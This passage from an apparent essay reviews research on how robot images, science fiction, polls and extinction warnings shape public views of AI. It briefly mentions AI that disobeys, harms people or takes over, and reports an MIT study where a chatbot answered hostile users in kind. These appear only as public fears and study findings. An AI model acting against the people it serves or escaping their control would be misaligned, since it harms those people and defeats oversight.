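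Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also found no striking mismatch between the pictures and the articles. I think they were a little generous. Robots most often illustrated articles on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They considered this largely suitable because engineers use the method in robotics, but programs without a body, such as those that play board games, also learn this way.

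Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*. They took images from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI, and used software to group them. According to the German team, robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

The two studies can both be right, because they sampled different publications at different times. A national newspaper that interviews a scientist can send a photographer, while a small website that needs a picture for every item may have to take one from a photo library. The studies overlap only in 2019, when the German papers were still printing pictures of robots more often than they did later. Nationality seems a less likely explanation, because the German team cites an earlier conference presentation by Kong, who found people in 72% of The New York Times's images of AI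 and 85% of China Daily's.

The counting method could also have affected the results. Zhai and colleagues used software that groups images by how similar they look, whereas the German team had people record what each image showed. Suppose a sample contains 20 white robots on blue backgrounds, 15 scientists in laboratories, 15 executives on stages and 15 artists in studios. Software might well put the robots in one group and the people in three, making robots the largest group, while somebody counting by hand would find 45 people and 20 robots.

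The text of news articles wasn't especially gloomy either. Brewer and colleagues found that American coverage of AI between March and October 2020 presented it as a source of progress more often than as a danger out of control, by 55% to 33%. In the German sample, slightly more articles stressed opportunities than risks. Javorsky's experience may still have been typical of articles about extinction, which are only a small part of the news about AI.

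Better Images of AI, a nonprofit based in London, wants editors to stop using pictures of robots and glowing brains. It warns that such pictures give people unrealistic expectations and hide the fact that people build AI and are responsible for it, which may feed fears of an apocalypse. The organisation commissions artists to make alternatives that anyone can reuse. Mustaklem admires this work but couldn't find a suitable picture among the alternatives for a healthcare client, and thinks the problem is too big for one nonprofit. Mustaklem advises journalists to ask first what kind of AI the article is about, and to let the writer suggest what the picture should show.

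The advice is sound for accuracy alone, because a picture of a robot gives readers the wrong idea of a chatbot whether or not it frightens them. The argument about responsibility is also strong, and it resembles the FrameWorks Institute's advice to explain that people design AI. But neither the German researchers nor AIhub measured how readers reacted, so the claim that these pictures feed public fear still needs evidence.

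### Two pictures and a sentence

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that measured people's reactions in the United States. In March 2020, 1,936 adults read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, and a fourth read only the definition.

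The researchers also varied the pictures. Participants saw no picture, Amazon's Echo Dot speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, two real personal robots, or two film villains (a Terminator with Skynet's logo and Ultron, the rogue AI from an *Avengers* film). Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people each. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 2 was neutral.

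Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.55 after both, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after the doom sentence. Only the difference between the hopeful sentence and the doom sentence was statistically significant, with an effect size (d) of 0.17. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a reader of the doom sentence about 55% of the time, so a campaigner would notice the difference only with a very large audience.

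The pictures had no significant effect on their own. People who saw Skynet and Ultron were about as supportive, on average, as people who saw Siri or no picture. But the combination of text and picture mattered. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence beside Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the doom sentence beside the film villains.

Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning the effect of one thing depends on another. Suppose a picture of Ultron lowers support by 0.2 points beside a gloomy sentence but raises it by 0.2 beside a hopeful one, perhaps because the contrast makes the villain look silly. The picture would then have no effect on average, even though it changed opinions in both groups. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that many people knew too little about AI to draw any conclusion from a picture alone, so they relied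 on the words beside it.

The gap of 0.48 points is much larger than the effect of the sentences alone, but it compares the highest of 16 groups with the lowest, so the true difference is probably smaller. With groups of this size, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if no sentence or picture had any effect. The result probably isn't just chance, because the interaction was significant overall and the highest and lowest groups were the ones one would expect. Even the people who read about the end of humanity beside a picture of a Terminator were, on average, slightly in favour of AI.

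The experiment measured the effect of seeing one more picture, so its results don't rule out an effect from a century of stories about killer robots. The researchers assigned people to pictures at random, so those who saw Skynet and those who saw no picture had presumably watched about as many films beforehand. Any influence of those films would therefore be about the same in every group and wouldn't show up when the groups are compared.

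A proper test would need people who have never come across the idea of a robot uprising, and there are probably few left. One student in a later study said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

### People who watch science fiction

Researchers can't control which films people have already seen, so they have mostly compared people who already differ in what they watch and believe. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). When asked to describe AI in one word, 37% gave an answer such as "robot" or "android". But when asked directly whether they thought of AI as having a body, only 16% said yes, and about half said it depended on the context.

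People seem to be familiar with film robots without expecting them to become real. When respondents chose from a list of images that came to mind, 647 picked helpful robots and 527 picked killer robots. Only 228 thought AI could take over the world, while 624 thought it could replace people's jobs.

People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. Nader and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they asked respondents whether entertainment showed AI realistically. The table compares the 455 people who thought it did with the 175 who thought it didn't.

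| Belief | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment isn't realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about AI, among those with a view | 83% | 64% |

People who trusted films were somewhat more likely to expect an AI takeover. Nader and colleagues report this difference as significant, but judging by their published counts, it could easily be due to chance. People who trusted films were also less likely to think AI could take jobs or watch people, which fits the complaint that films make people worry about the wrong things. But they were much more optimistic too, which doesn't fit the claim that films make people afraid.

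Other surveys give similarly mixed results. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who watched science fiction nearly every day scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art than people who seldom or never watched it. They also scored 0.21 points higher on the belief that such programs will steal artists' styles and jobs. Science fiction fans may have stronger opinions about new technology, both good and bad.

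Differences like these can't show that films changed anybody's mind. Someone who already loves technology may watch more science fiction because of it. Someone who already thinks machines will take over may find *The Terminator* more realistic than other people do. A third factor, such as having friends who work with computers, could influence both what people watch and what they believe. The researchers adjusted for age, education, income and several other characteristics, but could adjust only for what they had measured.

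In their 2020 survey, Brewer and colleagues questioned the same people more than once to see whose opinions changed. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. But among people who watched science fiction, changes in support depended on their other habits, such as following the news and talking about technology. This is at least consistent with the experiment on Skynet and Ultron, in which the pictures made a difference only together with words.

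Films may also make viewers more comfortable with robots. Appel, Krause and colleagues argue in *Meaning Through Fiction* that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. If so, a survey question about "science fiction" in general would mix this effect with the wariness that other films cause. Researchers could learn more by questioning people before and after one widely watched film, as they did with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

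Newer research hasn't settled the matter. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the question to AGI in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* and looked at news and entertainment separately, but they too studied associations. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, and that its effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

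### Easy to picture, hard to believe

Recent interviews suggest how people can know these stories well but believe little of them. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. Half were interviewed in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024–25. Each student was asked to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and was asked separately what they really expected.

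Students found it easy to imagine bad futures. They described wars between humans and robots, or just answered "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer would understand. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without a prompt, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. Students were vaguer about good futures, and many described a world much like the present but with better appliances. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would wash the dishes.

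Most of the students thought science fiction contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six entirely unrealistic. Students generally placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative.

The participants were young, educated people in one city, and the interviewers asked about robots and AI together, so robots were likely to appear in the answers. Still, the study separates what people can imagine from what they think likely, which most surveys don't. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that people want good futures but lack ready-made stories about them. They want groups of citizens to start with a future they would like and work out how to reach it.

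This supports the argument that people need something definite to hope for. But more hopeful stories might not be enough, since the letters from 2050 made a good future attractive without making it believable. Working backwards from a good future has the advantage that people have to explain how to get there, which they can leave out of a letter or a film.

The students also relied less on films once they had used AI themselves. In the first round of interviews, science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. For some, though, the old films seemed less far-fetched now that a program could hold a conversation.

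People's expectations may also affect how they use AI. Scientific American describes a study at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, so the chatbot behaved much as they had feared. The study does not show that these expectations came from films.

Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. Their interviews weren't designed to measure how often this happens, but the article on killer robots in Popular Science is a good example. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in a newspaper that creating AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". His piece was prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who becomes a dangerously powerful AI. Popular Science treated Hawking's warning as little more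 than an advertisement for the film, and compared mentioning Skynet in a discussion of automation to mentioning King Arthur in an article about British national security.

The article made the reasonable point that talk of Skynet makes it harder to think clearly about lethal robots that armies might actually build. But it also relied on a judgement about the technology from Daniel H. Wilson, the author of *Robopocalypse*. Eight years before ChatGPT came out, he called the idea of an AI that could walk, talk and handle ordinary language "very fanciful" and thought such a system would be "overkill for any problem".

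The Engagious focus groups' discussion of the break-in at Hugging Face showed that people don't always dismiss a danger that reminds them of a film. Hawking had no comparable incident to point to. People may be less likely to dismiss a warning that resembles fiction when part of what it describes has already happened.

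## What polls and past warnings show

In the experiments with AI messages, most readers answered questions within minutes of reading a single text. Polls record what people think after years of films, news and warnings, and several pollsters have now repeated their questions about AI. The results are good evidence of what worries the public and whether the worry is growing, but much weaker evidence of why, because pollsters can't keep a warning from half the country and compare the two halves.

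### Fears in people's own words

A poll that lists the dangers of AI suggests dangers people might not have thought of themselves. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) instead asked 330 Americans to write down their own fears and hopes. The participants matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They wrote their answers on a website before seeing what 100 prominent people in AI had said.

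Job losses were the most common theme, with 144 mentions, followed by medicine and other social services (74, mostly hopes), irresponsible use of AI (66), help with repetitive tasks (65) and misinformation (55). Losing control of AI wasn't in the top five, although the paper's abstract says that the public "fears AI getting out of control". Participants also voted on pairs of fears and hopes taken from the interviews with prominent people, and loss of control may have seemed more important to them when it was shown as an option. On average, they rated their hope 0.8 points higher than their fear on scales from 0 to 10.

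When polls give people a list of risks to choose from, job losses also rank well above catastrophe, but a surprising number of people still choose catastrophe. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for their thinking. A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked Americans to rate several risks.

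| Survey | How people answered | Job losses | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreira and colleagues | In their own words | Most common theme | Loss of control not in the top five |
| Anthropic | From a list of fears | 64% | 27% feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | By rating each risk | 65% saw a high risk | 33% saw a high risk of human extinction |

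In the poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, but the question didn't define "high." Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably call that high, since few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The poll therefore doesn't show whether the public is more pessimistic than AI researchers. It also found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, while half thought it was good for them personally. Optimism bias would produce a gap like this, though people may simply like a tool whose wider effects worry them.

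### Worried, but voting on other things

Concern about an issue is different from its *salience*, which is how high people rank it among the problems they think matter. In October 2026, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the congressional elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). That put AI eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and far behind the economy (84%). Voters could call any number of issues very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight issues, and many of the 44% must have chosen several besides AI.

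*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a similar gap in a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In the survey, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but respondents overall ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

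The paper suggests that people see AI as part of a wider set of grievances about insecure work, powerful companies and a system that isn't on their side. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average. If people do see AI as part of these wider grievances, polls that list it as a separate issue underestimate its political weight. For example, a translator who fears losing work to a chatbot may tell a pollster that the economy matters most.

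Voters have firmer opinions about data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% dislike political leaders who support data centres in their area, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. Data centres use local water and electricity, which is a familiar kind of harm to residents, and a council can refuse permission for them.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

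CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, about a week after Coxon's thread. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both wishes can be met only if China slows down too, and Xi had just dismissed Amodei's proposal.

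The preference for caution extends beyond the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between two hypothetical regulations at a time. The researchers randomly varied whether the regulations put safety or innovation first, who would regulate, and whether they would do so nationally or internationally. This let them measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

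People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. This 12-point gap was around four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. It was smaller in India and not statistically significant in China. People who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, but this correlation can't show that frightening people would strengthen their preference for safety. The survey also can't show how many people would give up something else they want from government to get safer AI.

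### Different expectations

Some warnings may fail because the public doesn't expect AI to become powerful enough to do what they describe. In *The AI Expectations Gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared a survey of 10,980 American adults with a poll of 1,334 of its own staff, both from August. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by then, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

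Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. About a quarter of each group thought that current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten of the staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of the staff.

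A warning about superintelligence depends on the staff's view of the future. Someone who thinks AI will never run a laboratory has no reason to fear that it will take over the world. That person may need evidence of how fast AI is progressing before discussing the danger. The staff's expectations aren't neutral evidence, because their company's value depends on what people think AI will do. The staff may still be right, since they use the newest models every day.

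### Why rising concern is hard to explain

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest of these trends. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement were all released in that period, so the timing is equally consistent with the warnings or the technology having caused the rise. Later warnings seem to have had little effect on this measure in that age group, but concern kept growing among younger adults and reached 55%.

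*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 percentage points from April 2025. The share who expected fewer jobs rose 14 points to 70%. The newer poll's margin of error was 3.3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain changes this large. Quinnipiac's results may differ from Pew's because Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, as 37% did in 2026. Someone could give that answer every year while gradually coming to believe that AI does more harm than good.

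Between the two Quinnipiac polls, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, news organisations reported suicides linked to chatbots, and residents across the country fought data centres. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. AI also became more capable, and more people used it at work. Any of these could have increased concern, and some probably caused others, since companies issue more warnings when their models improve.

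Expectations can change quickly too. In September 2026, Morning Consult repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery, and the public's figure had risen from 39% to 44%, NDTV reports. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay appeared that month, but people may have been responding to AI's achievements, such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

A better comparison would follow people whom a warning reached and people whom it didn't. The estimated effect of the warning would then be

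effect = (R₂ − R₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

where R is the level of concern among the people it reached, U is the level among the others, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose concern rose from 60% to 70% among people who saw Coxon's thread and from 50% to 57% among people who didn't. A simple comparison would credit the thread with ten points, but this one would credit it with three. Even three could be too many, because people who follow AI researchers on X also see more of the other news about AI.

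### What followed the open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote its warning of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The leading companies carried on training. The Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May and asked only that the world treat that risk as a priority.

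In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters endorsed the statement's wording in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Of 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024, only about 40% did. Respondents could agree that something should be "a global priority" without saying what should rank below it, so the question measured their concern but not how important they considered the issue compared with others.

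Politicians took up the language quickly. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated the statement's warning of a "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues see these events as signs that talk of existential risk is shaping policy, and they cite critics who think such talk steered American lawmakers away from present-day harms.

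They are persuasive about the speech and the bill, which plainly borrowed from the warnings. They are less convincing when they cite Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump and Marc Andreessen's with Vice President JD Vance, because an alliance is poor evidence that a politician has adopted an ally's fears. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH, and Andreessen doesn't have those fears himself. His manifesto treated regulation as an enemy.

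The actions of governments and funders in late 2023 are a better test of whether extinction crowded out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mostly on present-day harms. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about AI's wider effects on society. The summit gives some support to the worry of Nature's editors, but the order and the foundations' pledges give it little.

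In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second call, this time for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Polls matter directly to this proposal because public support is one of its conditions. The CBS poll of September 2026 suggests that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, but a ban on superintelligence would not affect most present uses of AI. A pollster would have to explain the difference between stopping AI and banning superintelligence before asking about the ban.

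### What people searched for

Search data shows what people look up without a pollster prompting them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used Google Trends to track searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents were suing OpenAI.

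The timing suggests that reports of a death made people curious about rules for AI when predictions of extinction hadn't. But the harm in the reports wasn't only more immediate. It had already happened, to a named person who used a familiar product, and a lawsuit gave readers an obvious reason to ask what the law required of the company. The reports were also frightening, so the searches are no evidence that hopeful news would have drawn more interest.

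Google Trends is also a crude measure, because it shows how popular a search is compared with other searches rather than how many people made it. A person alarmed by the extinction statement might have searched for a signatory's name, or read the article without searching for anything. Searches for regulation could have risen partly because lawmakers were reacting to the same deaths. The paper calls the data illustrative and warns that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting campaigns.

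### The audience for a frightening book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list, but sales don't show whether a book changes minds or sells mainly to people who already agree. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 gives some idea. Before the talk, respondents put the chance of an AI disaster at about 50% on average. Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard question assumed that companies would carry on largely unhindered, which probably raised the estimates, but the event must also have attracted many people who were already worried.

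They also agreed with the extinction statement far more often than the public had. Before the event, 93% agreed and 73% agreed strongly. Afterwards, 96% agreed and 85% agreed strongly. Because so many already agreed, the talk could mostly just strengthen their agreement.

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, a median estimate that rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Participants had chosen from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median moved up by one range, which counts as 20 points even if the people concerned had moved only from 59% to 61%. The average rose by about six points. The comparison also leaves out 40 of the 129 people who took the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the true effect was smaller.

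Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. But only 16 of the 89 respondents had previously heard little or nothing, so the people whom such a talk influences most may be the least likely to attend.

### *The Day After*

Campaigners who hope that one vivid warning could change public opinion often point to *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. It follows ordinary people in and around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence, Kansas, before the attack and as survivors sicken afterwards. About 100 million people watched it. The audience reported for Coxon's posts was similar in size, but those readers spent a few seconds on the warning rather than an evening.

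*From Catastrophic to Concrete* counts the film among those that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public. It cites a 1989 article by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak on the film's effect on attitudes related to nuclear war. But even a large change in viewers' attitudes wouldn't show that the film had changed policy. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, but by then four years had passed and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

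As with the warnings about AI, the film's timing makes its effect hard to isolate. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than three months earlier, and new American missiles were arriving in Western Europe that month. A huge crowd had marched against nuclear weapons in New York in 1982. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would only partly solve the problem, because people who already feared nuclear war might have been more likely, or less likely, to watch.

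Nuclear war was easier to picture than an AI takeover. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older people remembered cities destroyed by ordinary bombs in the Second World War. The film could show a missile leaving its silo without explaining why it was dangerous. A film about AI has to persuade viewers that the machine could exist, that it would disobey, and that people couldn't stop it.

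The remedy for the nuclear threat was also easier to understand. Two governments owned most of the weapons, inspectors could count missiles, and fewer missiles meant less destruction. Campaigners were already asking both sides to freeze their arsenals before *The Day After* appeared. Nobody has an equally simple way to count dangerous AI systems, and experts disagree about which ones are dangerous. An equally powerful film about AI might frighten people without giving them such a clear demand to make.

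### What alarm has cost

The attack on Altman's home in early 2026 is the most serious known act that people have linked to stories of AI doom. One attack can't show how often such stories lead to violence, and a poll of a thousand people is too small to detect something so rare. But the attack does mean that such stories may sometimes lead to violence, so writers who describe a company as a threat to everyone's life have good reason to reject violence explicitly.

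Distress is probably more common, but the polls measure it only indirectly. In the Seismic survey, 60% of students worried that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. Their worry was about jobs, so predictions of extinction can't be blamed for it. Some of it may also be justified, in which case the harm comes partly from AI itself and not only from people who talk about it.

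Interviews can show helplessness more clearly than poll percentages. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. He mentioned *Terminator* and said, in the report Boston 25 News carried, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Witte's model predicts this reaction when people see a threat but no remedy, though Theusch may also be right that one driver has little influence over AI.

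Polls show little sign so far that the warnings have lost credibility. More than three years after the pause letter, concern is at least as high as before, and most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but that doesn't seem to have persuaded the public, since 67% disapprove of how he handles AI. Most of the best-known warnings, including Coxon's, have not yet reached a date by which they must prove true or false.
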